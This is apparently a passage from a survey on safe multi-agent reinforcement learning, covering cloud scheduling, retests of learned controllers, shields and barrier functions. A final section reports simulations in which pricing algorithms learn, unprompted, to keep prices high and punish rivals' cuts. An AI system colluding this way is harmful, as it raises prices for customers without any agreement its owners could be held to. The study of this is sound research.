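Agents that cannot communicate much need another way to respect a shared limit. In edge computing, devices such as phones and cameras can process a task themselves or offload it to a nearby server. The 2025 paper *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* gives each device an agent that solves its own constrained problem. The agents coordinate through a shared, occasionally updated list of limits on how often they may offload. The paper proves guarantees under what it calls "mild assumptions" and reports that the method outperforms centralised and fully independent learners, especially in large systems.

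Limiting how often each device offloads does not limit how many offload at once. Suppose a server can handle ten tasks at a time, and 100 devices each offload 10 percent of the time. The average load is ten, but if the devices decide independently, more than ten will offload in about 42 percent of intervals. The server therefore needs a queue or spare capacity, or the devices need tighter limits that leave the server partly idle.

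*Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers* (Zhang, Ye and Strbac, 2026) handles each limit according to how much violation is tolerable. One agent picks the next task from a queue of up to ten, and a second assigns it to a server. Some lateness is tolerable, so the first agent learns to predict missed deadlines and prioritizes urgent tasks. A server cannot run a task without enough free processors, so a simple shield stops the second agent from assigning tasks to servers that have too few.

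The simulated tests used task records from Alibaba, with 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios. By the end of training, the measure of missed deadlines was 0.18, within the tolerance of 0.25. Without the safety mechanisms, it was 1.11. The mechanisms did not raise energy costs in this case, which were 1.07 percent above the theoretical minimum with them and 3.85 percent above it without them. Running tasks in order of arrival also met the deadline limit, but its energy costs were 28.65 percent above the minimum.

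The two limits also differ in when they take effect. The agents had to learn to meet deadlines, so the deadline limit held only once training was well advanced. The capacity check requires no learning and applies from the first training step. It would still protect capacity if an agent kept learning in operation, but the agent could start missing deadlines again whenever the workload changed.

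## Three learned cloud controllers retested against ordinary rules

Most of the learned controllers described so far beat a hand-written rule in their designers' own tests, but few have reached production. The usual explanation is that a real cloud is harsher than a test because measurements arrive late, demand jumps, and other customers' software competes for the same machines. In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues published a study that examined whether the evidence supports this explanation by subjecting three influential learned controllers to disturbances and comparing them with ordinary rules.

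### The three controllers

DeepRM decides which waiting job a cluster should start next. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on simulated jobs to minimise average slowdown, which is a job's time from arrival to completion divided by its running time. The agent learned to keep large jobs waiting even when there was room for them, so that small jobs arriving soon after could start at once. Under heavy load, this gave a lower average slowdown than Tetris*, a hand-written rule that starts jobs whenever they fit, but large jobs waited longer.

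Decima schedules data-processing jobs made of stages, some of which cannot start until others finish. It chooses which stage runs next and how much of the cluster each job gets. In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2018) trained it in a simulator and ran it on a real 25-machine cluster, where the average job completion time was 21 percent lower than under the best rule. The comparison was demanding because they retuned the rule for every experiment. However, Decima's performance depended heavily on its training. When a new job arrived every 45 seconds on average, jobs took 65 seconds under a Decima trained at that rate, 91 under the tuned rule, and 105 under a Decima trained on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds.

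The third controller is an autoscaler that changes both the number of containers and their size. Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini (2019), in *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning*, tested it in simulation and on a prototype. The autoscaler stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and unlike the other two controllers, it keeps learning while it runs.

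### Nine predictions

Khilji and colleagues applied three disturbances to each controller:

- Delayed measurements: the controllers act on old data, ten seconds old in the Rossi tests.
- Heavy-tailed workloads: a few jobs are extremely long. In the distribution used for DeepRM and Rossi, one job in a thousand lasts at least a hundred times as long as the shortest.
- Altered inputs: small changes to the learned controller's observations push it towards a different action, while the rule still receives the true values.

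They made nine predictions, that every learned controller would degrade more than a rule under every disturbance. Before running any disturbed test, they wrote down the rule, the measure, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test, so they could not choose a convenient comparison afterwards. They compared each learned controller with the strongest rule in its system's released code. The table shows the learned controller's lead over 30 paired runs, with a minus sign where the rule did better. The units differ between rows.

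| Controller (measure) | Delay | Heavy tail | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM (slowdown) | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Rossi (cost) | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima (completion time) | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that held, both for Rossi, mean little because the rule was already 85.8 cost units ahead without any disturbance. The statistical test checks only whether the controller or the rule is ahead after the disturbance, not which one's performance dropped more. A controller that starts behind therefore seems fragile, while one that starts far ahead can seem robust even after losing most of its lead.

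The altered inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70 percent of states but hardly affected its slowdown, perhaps because many of its actions are about equally good. But the attack did no more damage when Khilji and colleagues retrained DeepRM with three jobs to choose from instead of ten, which counts against that explanation.

### A rule that collapsed under delay

Rossi's lead of 965 units is mostly due to the poor rule it was compared with. That rule, supplied with its simulator, adds capacity when usage is above a threshold and removes it when usage is below. Working from data that is ten seconds old, the rule keeps adding copies after an overload has passed, then keeps removing them until the service is overloaded again. In the test, it swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies allowed.

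Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaler has protections against this. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, it calculates every 15 seconds

copies wanted = copies now × (usage / target usage), rounded up

so five copies at 80 percent usage with a target of 50 percent become eight. It does nothing if usage is within 10 percent of the target. Before removing copies, it looks back over its recommendations from the past five minutes and uses the highest, so one outdated low reading cannot remove copies that the service needed a minute ago.

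Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller with a 50 percent target and repeated the Rossi tests:

| Condition | Rossi's lead over supplied rule | Rossi's lead over Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Ten-second delay | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The Rossi controller kept a lead over the ordinary rule only under delay, and that lead was about a fortieth of the original. Across eight settings of the Kubernetes-equivalent rule, the controller's lead under delay never exceeded 62 units, and the rule did better in five of them.

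In the three conditions without delay, the Kubernetes equivalent did about 54 units worse than the supplied rule, probably because it keeps extra copies running after each peak. But it avoids a loss of more than 900 units when measurements arrive late.

Part of DeepRM's lead under delay also came from the test's design. When outdated information led Tetris* to make a choice that was no longer possible, the test software made it do nothing. This happened in 69 percent of steps. Letting Tetris* start the first job that fitted instead cut DeepRM's lead by 63 percent.

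*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from a simulator comparison of six learning algorithms with a properly configured rule, Kubernetes' own with a 70 percent usage target. Excluding learners that constantly missed their targets, the rule was cheapest on all six demand patterns. On bursty demand, one learner missed 54 percent fewer targets than the rule but cost 24 percent more. A rule with a lower usage target would also cost more and miss fewer targets, so this doesn't show that learning is better than simply making the rule more cautious. Some of the reported counts of missed targets also exceed the number of steps in a run, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

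### Decima's missing comparison

Khilji and colleagues trained Decima with its released code and reduced average completion time by 3.0 percent compared with a rule that divides the cluster into fixed shares. This does not refute the originally reported 21 percent reduction, which was measured on a real cluster against a much better tuned rule. The released code cannot be used to check that figure because it contains only a simulator and two simple rules.

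They also ran Decima against a scheduler that favours the job with the least work remaining, which they describe as a stronger opponent. Their own results suggest that it was weaker than the fixed shares, so Decima's win over it adds little. Under delay, Decima beat this scheduler by about 1.8 million units and the fixed shares by 716,000. Under heavy-tailed workloads, the margins were 410,000 and 8,000.

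The result also depended on the size of the delay, which testing at a single setting would not have shown. Decima won all 30 runs at the main delay setting, but the fixed shares won 24 of 30 at a quarter of that setting.

### Freezing the learner reverses the result

The Rossi autoscaler gave the most important result for systems that adapt in operation. Under the ten-second delay, the version that kept learning beat the supplied rule by 965.1 units, while a copy that had stopped learning lost to the same rule by 233.7 units.

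Delay is only part of the reason. Even with no disturbance, the frozen copy cost 608.9 units, three times the 204.1 of the learning version. Each system first had to behave as originally published, and the frozen copy failed this check, so Khilji and colleagues based their results on the learning version. The frozen copy probably does worse because its table contains poor estimates for situations the agent has rarely met, and it can no longer correct them by learning.

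Engineers like to test a fixed copy of a controller because they can repeat the test exactly. But when a controller keeps learning in operation, as this one does, the copy they test differs from the controller that will run. Zhang and colleagues also froze their policies after training, so their results may not apply to agents that continue learning.

Testing an agent while it learns gives a result for only one learning history. The 30 Rossi windows all come from a single run, so they show how one learner performed over time. Another learner that had met the same events in a different order might have learned something else. A steady delay also gives an agent time to adapt that a sudden delay does not. A convincing test would start several copies with different experience and change the conditions partway through. Even then, the policy will have changed a month after passing, so the operator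 has to keep measuring.

Freezing a live agent when it misbehaved would have made matters much worse here. If the supplied rule cost the same in both tests, freezing added about 1,200 units under delay. Switching to the Kubernetes equivalent would have added 23 units under delay and saved 32 without it. A fallback should therefore be a separate rule that engineers have tested, as in SOL, not the latest policy with learning switched off.

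### A target to hold or a cost to weigh

The penalty score in the Rossi tests gives missed service targets a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and configuration changes 0.01. The learning version made about 1,500 changes per test window and the supplied rule made 56, but with such a small weight the difference barely affects the score. Raising the weight for changes to 0.30 increases the rule's lead in undisturbed conditions about fivefold, but doesn't change the winner of any comparison. On a shared platform, each change could also disturb other workloads.

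Khilji and colleagues argue that no choice of reward weights would be right for a service-level objective, because the objective is a condition the system must meet. More accurate measurements would not help, since the mistake is in the form of the reward. They want designers to take objectives from the service's contract and treat them as hard limits or as a preferred range of outcomes. They would also build in what engineers already know about actions. An agent has to learn how a busy platform will react to a change, but it does not need experience to rule out removing a copy that does not exist or placing a container on a full machine.

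The argument is stronger for a rack's power limit than for response-time targets, which already allow some slow requests. A hard limit also gives an agent no guidance once demand makes the limit impossible to meet. Someone must then decide which failures are worse, which again means assigning weights to them.

### What the tests leave out

All of the retests ran in simulators, which omit contention between programs, very short bursts and irregular scheduling delays. The controllers could rank differently on real containers. If every change to a container briefly slows the service, a controller that makes 27 times as many changes will lose more performance. Khilji and colleagues say that the simulators' limits don't undermine their comparisons, because both controllers faced the same simulated conditions, but those conditions could still favour the controller that makes more changes.

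Three controllers are also a small sample, and DeepRM and Decima come from overlapping research teams. The study attributes weak comparisons to publication incentives. Its tests show that the comparisons were weak, but they did not measure what reviewers reward.

Khilji and colleagues name interference from other tenants as a likely cause of failure but did not test it, which is the study's largest omission for shared systems. They also tested each learned controller alone, so their results do not show how several learners affect one another. Such interaction was the main problem when twelve learners shared a serverless platform.

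### Whether learning has earned its place in production

Khilji and colleagues state that reinforcement learning for running cloud services "is not used in production at scale". *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) also found "very few, if any" learned cluster schedulers in production and attributed this to how hard their decisions are to understand.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Microsoft's SelfTune, which its designers describe as using reinforcement learning, tunes a setting that determines how many background jobs run at once on each machine. Karthikeyan and colleagues reported in 2023 that it was running on about a third of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines, and that operators were extending it to the rest. But it tunes a hand-written scheduler, and developers can limit the range of each parameter. The claim holds up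 better for agents that make the scheduling decisions themselves. *Learning to Score* (2026) raises concerns about the safety of fully learned schedulers, and it also keeps the existing scheduler, learning only the weights in its scoring formula.

The case against giving agents more control is that the tasks where learning could help more are also riskier. Khilji and colleagues find the most credible results in load balancing and simple scaling, where ordinary rules already work well, so the gain rarely justifies running a learned component. Moving services between machines offers more scope for learning, but mistakes there are hard to reverse. When Mao and colleagues introduced DeepRM, they conceded that simple rules are often easier to explain, verify and adopt step by step.

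Google has kept some of those advantages with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve developed a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines. The learning took place in a simulator built from past workloads, and the data centres run the resulting rule as ordinary code, which engineers can read and debug. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve with several other optimisers that score their candidates in simulators or similar test software, and finds reports of production use only for AlphaEvolve.

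## Filters that block unsafe joint actions

Engineers can inspect AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule before using it, but a policy that keeps learning may change afterward. Shielding avoids this problem by checking each action instead of the policy that produced it. Unlike many limits built into training, a shield also works from the first step.

### How a shield works

Suppose a learning agent controls the fan in a server room that must never get hotter than 30 degrees. Each minute, the servers add up to 3 degrees and the fan removes 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on its speed. The agent can raise or lower the speed by one step a minute, with immediate effect. Engineers would build the shield as follows:

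1. They write the limit as a formal rule, here "always (temperature ≤ 30)". Researchers use temporal logic for this, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time.
2. They build a model that lists the states (temperature and fan speed) and, for each action, every state that could follow. The model can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the price of electricity.
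3. They compute the states from which the agent can always stay safe. Starting with every state at or below 30 degrees, a program removes those where each available action might break the rule. With the fan off, 29 and 30 degrees go immediately, and so does 30 degrees at speed 1. In the next round, 28 degrees with the fan off goes too, because its best action may lead to 30 degrees at speed 1. The program stops when a round removes nothing.
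4. The shield blocks any action that might leave the remaining states. The agent may keep the fan off at 24 degrees but not at 25, because the room could then reach 28 with the fan still off.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to apply a shield. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses from a list of permitted actions. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

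If the system starts in one of the safe states and the model includes everything that can happen, no shielded policy can break the rule. This holds even if the policy is random or changes every ten seconds, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof whenever the agent learns. The model does not need exact probabilities either. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) computes shields from only a list of possible transitions. But if the servers can actually add 4 degrees a minute, the guarantee fails, because even the fan's top speed cannot hold the temperature.

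### Two safe requests that break the cap

Now suppose two autoscalers share a rack with a power cap of 100 units. The rack is drawing 85, and each agent wants 10 more. The table shows the total draw for each joint action:

| | B holds | B takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 85 | 95 |
| A takes 10 | 95 | 105 |

Either request is safe alone, but both together exceed the limit, as with the two autoscalers that shared ten spare cores. A filter that checks each request separately would therefore approve both. Giving each agent half of the 15 spare units is safe, but an agent that needs 10 then gets only 7.5, even when the other needs none.

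How much this caution costs depends on how often the requests coincide. Suppose each agent needs 10 units in a random fifth of all minutes, has no use for less, and finds the rack at 85 each time:

| Rule | Requests met | Minutes over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100% | 4% |
| One shield that sees both requests | 90% | 0% |
| A always has priority, B always holds | 50% | 0% |
| 7.5 units each | 0% | 0% |

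### One shield for all agents

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built a central shield that checks the agents' joint action. It replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' choices as possible, and penalises the agents whose actions it changed. They also built factored shields, each covering one part of the map and only the agents inside it.

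They tested both on four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The figures are averages after 1,000 training episodes:

| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

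Neither kind of shield allowed a collision. The central shield also raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because the agents had fewer bad actions to explore. Raising the penalty for collisions was less effective. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried this with a simpler learning method, some collisions remained, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets.

A central shield scales poorly because each extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions it must cover. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. A central shield must also receive every agent's choice before any takes effect, which requires constant communication.

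Factored shields scale better than a central shield. In a different task with four agents, too many for a central shield, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another, although the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second layout.

When an agent crosses from one shield's area to another's, both shields must allow the move, and the agent waits if either blocks it. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents got stuck at these borders because the shields blocked safe moves. Factored shields might suit a data centre where each rack has its own power limit. The shields for both racks would have to allow a job to move between them. Factored shields would not help with two autoscalers on the same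 rack.

### Separate shields that rely on promises

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one shield per agent, and these work without communication. For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action, such as both autoscalers holding. It then checks the agents' other actions one at a time and permits an action only if every joint action it makes possible is safe. If A's request is checked first, it passes because B can only hold at that point. B's request then fails because A might take 10 units at the same moment. A may therefore request units in this state while B must hold, though the algorithm may give B priority in other states.

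Melcer and colleagues report that agents with separate shields performed about as well as agents with a central one, and never broke the safety rule. But the method still requires computing the central shield first, so it does not remove the limit on size. Every agent must also be able to work out the same safety-relevant information, in this case the rack's total draw. Melcer and colleagues acknowledge in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that most real tasks do not meet that condition.

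In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid the central shield. In their main test, ten cars drive in a line. Nine of them are learning agents, which must stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. A car cannot stop the car behind from running into it, so most cars cannot guarantee their own safety alone. The rearmost car's shield therefore guarantees that it never hits the car ahead, the next car's shield relies on that guarantee, and so on up the line. These guarantees still hold if the cars' policies change, because the shields enforce them.

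A shield for a single agent took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine agents could use a copy. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to compute a central shield for three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 percent of the work done. On a simplified version of that problem, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with three seconds for the separate shields.

The shielded cars had no accidents in the tests, but they kept larger gaps. Agents were scored on the total distance between cars, where lower is better. The shielded agents scored 26,435, while the best unshielded agents scored 16,854 by driving close together and risking a crash. These unshielded agents had trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and a penalty for unsafe states. In a simulated chemical plant with ten agents, shielding did not involve this trade-off, and the shielded agents scored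 better, at 172 against 291 for the best unshielded ones.

Both results rely on training the agents in sequence, so that each learns after the agents that affect it have finished. Agents that all keep learning in operation would lose this advantage but would still be safe. The promises must also form a chain with no loops. Engineers have to write them by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

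In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli let every agent rely on promises from all the others. Such circular reasoning can fail, as when two drivers enter a junction because each assumes the other will stop. Their method therefore checks a whole set of promises, called a contract, at once. It confirms that the promises together imply the safety rule, then looks for states where each agent has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. During training, a selector tries different approved contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward.

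One of their tasks shows why promises help. Two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary separate shield never lets the runner through a door, because the others might step off their plates. If the other two promise to stay, the runner can go. A cloud service could similarly move to a new machine if another agent promised to keep its old place free.

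Adalat and colleagues tested six tasks with two or three learning agents each. In three of them, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the safety rule. In the others, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary ones and came close to a centrally controlled team, although the paper shows this only as curves from three runs per setting. The search examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts for a task and approved up to 390. But no task had more than two approved contracts that required more than the safety rule, so the tests are weak evidence about choosing from a large library of contracts.

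A contract would only partly solve the power problem. B could promise to hold whenever A has urgent work, but only if B can observe when A has urgent work. Otherwise the contract must fix in advance which agent gives way, and the system would meet fewer requests than it would with a central shield. The safety proof also assumes that agents switch contracts only when an episode restarts. A cloud service runs continuously, so before a switch the operator would have to confirm that the system's current state is safe under the new contract.

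### The cost of caution

A shield can prevent every accident by preventing almost everything. In April 2026, Yang and Yoshida, in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compared two shields for agents that cross a small grid and see only nearby cells. The strict shield applies one rule in all situations and often forces agents to stay where they are. The flexible shield adapts its rule to what the agents can see. The table shows results for agents that moved at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles:

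| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Collided | Shield had no safe action | Reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Strict | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 cells | Flexible | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | Nothing nearby | Flexible | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 1 cell | Flexible | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | Flexible | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

With two agents, the strict shield eliminated collisions, but far fewer agents ended up at their targets than with no shield. In a further test on a three-by-three grid, agents trained under the strict shield did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under it, because the shield rarely let them move. Operators should therefore measure how much useful work a shielded agent does as well as how many violations it avoids.

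The flexible shield has a different weakness. When the agents see too little, it may find no action it can guarantee to be safe, yet the agents must still act. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that then permits only the least risky actions. This fallback is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### Barrier functions for continuous systems

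Power, temperature and speed vary continuously, which makes it hard to list every state. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h(x) that is zero or more when state x is safe, and the filter permits an action only if

ḣ(x) + α · h(x) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The system may therefore approach its limit only more and more slowly. If the agents act at fixed intervals, the rule becomes that h may shrink by at most a share α per step. For the rack, h could be the 15 spare units. With α = 0.5, the total draw may rise from 85 to 92.5, then to 96.25, and it never passes 100. When agents propose more than this, the filter chooses the closest action that satisfies the rule. The two autoscalers still have to share the 7.5 units available in the first step.

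Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. In the server room, a function that measured only the distance to the limit would wrongly classify 28 degrees with the fan off as safe.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, trained a neural network to imitate such a filter and presented the results at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. The network adds a correction to the actions of a trained MAPPO policy. In the test, agents had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or straying out of bounds:

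| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety limits | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Barrier network | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The barrier network removed about nine tenths of MAPPO's violations with little loss in task performance. But the paper's abstract says that the method "consistently achieves zero-violation safety constraints", although the reported violation rate is 3.3 percent. Training only penalises the network for breaking the barrier condition, and nothing enforces the condition afterwards. It is also unclear what the violation rate measures, because the paper defines it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which would give 17 percent.

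Deng and colleagues froze the MAPPO policy before training the network, because a changing policy would have kept changing what the network had to learn. Agents that learn in operation would bring that problem back. Deng and colleagues also warn that frequent corrections can leave agents deadlocked in narrow passages.

With many agents, the safety conditions may contradict one another. Suppose a service must keep at least six cores to respond quickly enough to one neighbour, and at most five to leave room for another. No action satisfies both, so the filter has nothing to permit. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) addresses this problem for agents that must not collide. Its method computes how each pair of agents can avoid colliding and uses this to correct unsafe actions from a learned policy. Safety for every pair does not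 guarantee safety for the group, because an agent may be able to avoid either of two others but not both. The learned policy therefore has to keep agents out of such situations.

Two papers from November 2026 continue this work. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses recursively feasible barrier functions, meaning that if the filter can permit an action now, it can also permit one at the next step. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trains the filter's behaviour into the policies, which then run without a filter. This could suit a frozen policy, but an agent that keeps learning could unlearn the safe behaviour.

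### When the model is wrong or agents come and go

Engineers often have to estimate a model from data. If 2 of the last 100 restarts of a service failed, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 percent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives each uncertain probability a range that very likely contains the true value. The shield assumes the worst value in that range.

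The operator sets the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule, say 5 percent. The shield blocks any choice whose worst-case risk exceeds what remains of that limit. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield can permit more choices. After 20 failures in 1,000 restarts, for example, the highest plausible rate falls to about 3 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on best estimates alone can exceed the limit.

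The method covers one agent in a system whose true probabilities stay the same. On a shared platform, neighbours that learn may change those probabilities, making past restarts poor evidence about future ones. The engineers could instead assume that the neighbours might do anything. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can compute shields that work even if agents outside the shielded group act as harmfully as possible. For the two autoscalers, such a shield would never let A take its 10 units while the rack draws 85, because B might take 10 too.

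New agents can also invalidate a model. Suppose a batch job that the model does not include starts on the rack and draws 12 units just as A takes its permitted 10. The draw jumps to 107. How much work it takes to include a newcomer depends on the kind of shield:

- Engineers must recompute a central shield.
- A factored shield already allows for agents arriving and leaving, up to a fixed number, and can make an arrival wait.
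- In the line of cars, an extra car at the back could use a copy of the existing shield, because it would make the same promise as the others.
- A contract needs a new check that includes the newcomer's promises.

An agent's departure can be more dangerous, because other agents may depend on a promise it no longer keeps. If one of the agents holding a door open crashes, the runner may be unable to get back. The operator of a shared platform would need to detect the loss and return the remaining agents to shields that do not rely on that promise.

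None of these papers reports a shield on a live cloud system. The multi-agent tests use grid worlds, simulated vehicles, a simulated chemical plant and similar small environments. Pranger and Könighofer note that shielding has rarely been applied even in reinforcement-learning research, which they attribute to a lack of convenient tools and the difficulty of building models. Their tool addresses the first problem, but users still have to supply a model.

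Some cloud limits are easy to model, such as the processor capacity that Zhang, Ye and Strbac's simple shield protected. Response times are much harder to model because they also depend on what neighbouring programs are doing. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the shield when engineers have neither a model nor a written safety rule. A learned shield may be wrong about situations missing from its training data, and on a cloud platform those are likely to include the rare overloads that operators most need it to prevent.

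## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

A shield blocks joint actions that someone has already classified as unsafe, but it is hard to list which combinations of prices are unsafe. Two neighbouring petrol stations may both lawfully charge high prices if they have not agreed to do so, because competition law mainly targets agreements between sellers. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Pricing algorithms could do this even if each one stays within every rule its owner has set.

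### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market to test whether algorithms would learn to collude without being instructed to. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. In each period, each seller simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices. Both use Q-learning, the method SmartOverclock used to choose processor speeds. Each algorithm's only input is the two prices from the previous period, so there are 225 possible states. It chooses at random at first, then does so less and less often. The sellers cannot send each other messages.

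Demand follows a logit model, a standard formula for how customers choose between similar products. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch to the cheaper product. In the main experiment μ is 0.25. Seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁ per period.

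If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be a price of about 1.47, with a profit of 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues place the actual profit π between these two values:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit, so Δ is 0 percent under competition and 100 percent under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the version studied most closely, it was 85 percent, so each seller earned about 44 percent more than under competition.

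### Punishing a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both algorithms set prices again. The table shows a typical case in which both had settled on a price of 1.78. The profits are calculated from the demand formula.

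| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Researchers cut A's price | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.225 |
| Next period, both algorithms respond | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A gains 0.032 from the cut and loses 0.073 in the next period alone. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut is unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. A lowers its price as soon as it regains control, even though B's last price was still high, so A's policy accounts for B's reaction.

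Two further tests support this reading. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and their profits stayed fairly close to the competitive level. When the sellers cared little about future profits, Δ dropped to 16 percent. Collusion weakened but persisted with more sellers, with Δ at 64 percent for three and 56 percent for four. Random entry and exit by one seller also weakened it, leaving Δ a little under 60 percent.

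### The sceptics' case

With moderate settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle, and they took several million when they explored a lot. Those 850,000 periods would last about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes, or 97 years if they changed them every hour.

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how Q-learning works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version argues that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It also objects that the competitors are all committed to the same algorithm. Real firms choose their own software and can replace it when it loses money.

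Calvano and colleagues concede much of this. They tested complications one at a time and left out lasting changes in a single seller's costs. With such changes, a rival might cut its price only because its supplies had become cheaper, and an algorithm that punished the cut would start a pointless price war.

There are decent replies to the objection that these algorithms learn too slowly. Profits began to rise long before the algorithms settled. Firms can also train algorithms in a simulator first, although this helps less than one might expect. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with others they had not trained with, Δ fell from 85 to about 20 percent, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. Δ then recovered most of the loss in under a tenth of the original learning time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) attributes the slow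 learning to Q-learning's use of a separate stored value for every price in every state. More advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same market, but only in some runs.

Prices may also stay high without any punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can settle on high prices once they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that this happens. Some economists call such collusion "spurious", since the algorithms have only failed to find a profitable price cut. Customers pay the same either way, but spurious collusion should be easier to break, because a rival with a better algorithm could find the price cut and take the customers.

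People can also disrupt collusion between pricing algorithms. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Prices started higher when participants could outsource pricing entirely, then fell in later rounds as people overrode the algorithms or undercut them. The paper reports "only limited evidence" that algorithms promote collusion when adoption is a choice. How far this applies to real shops depends on how often their managers intervene.

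### German petrol stations

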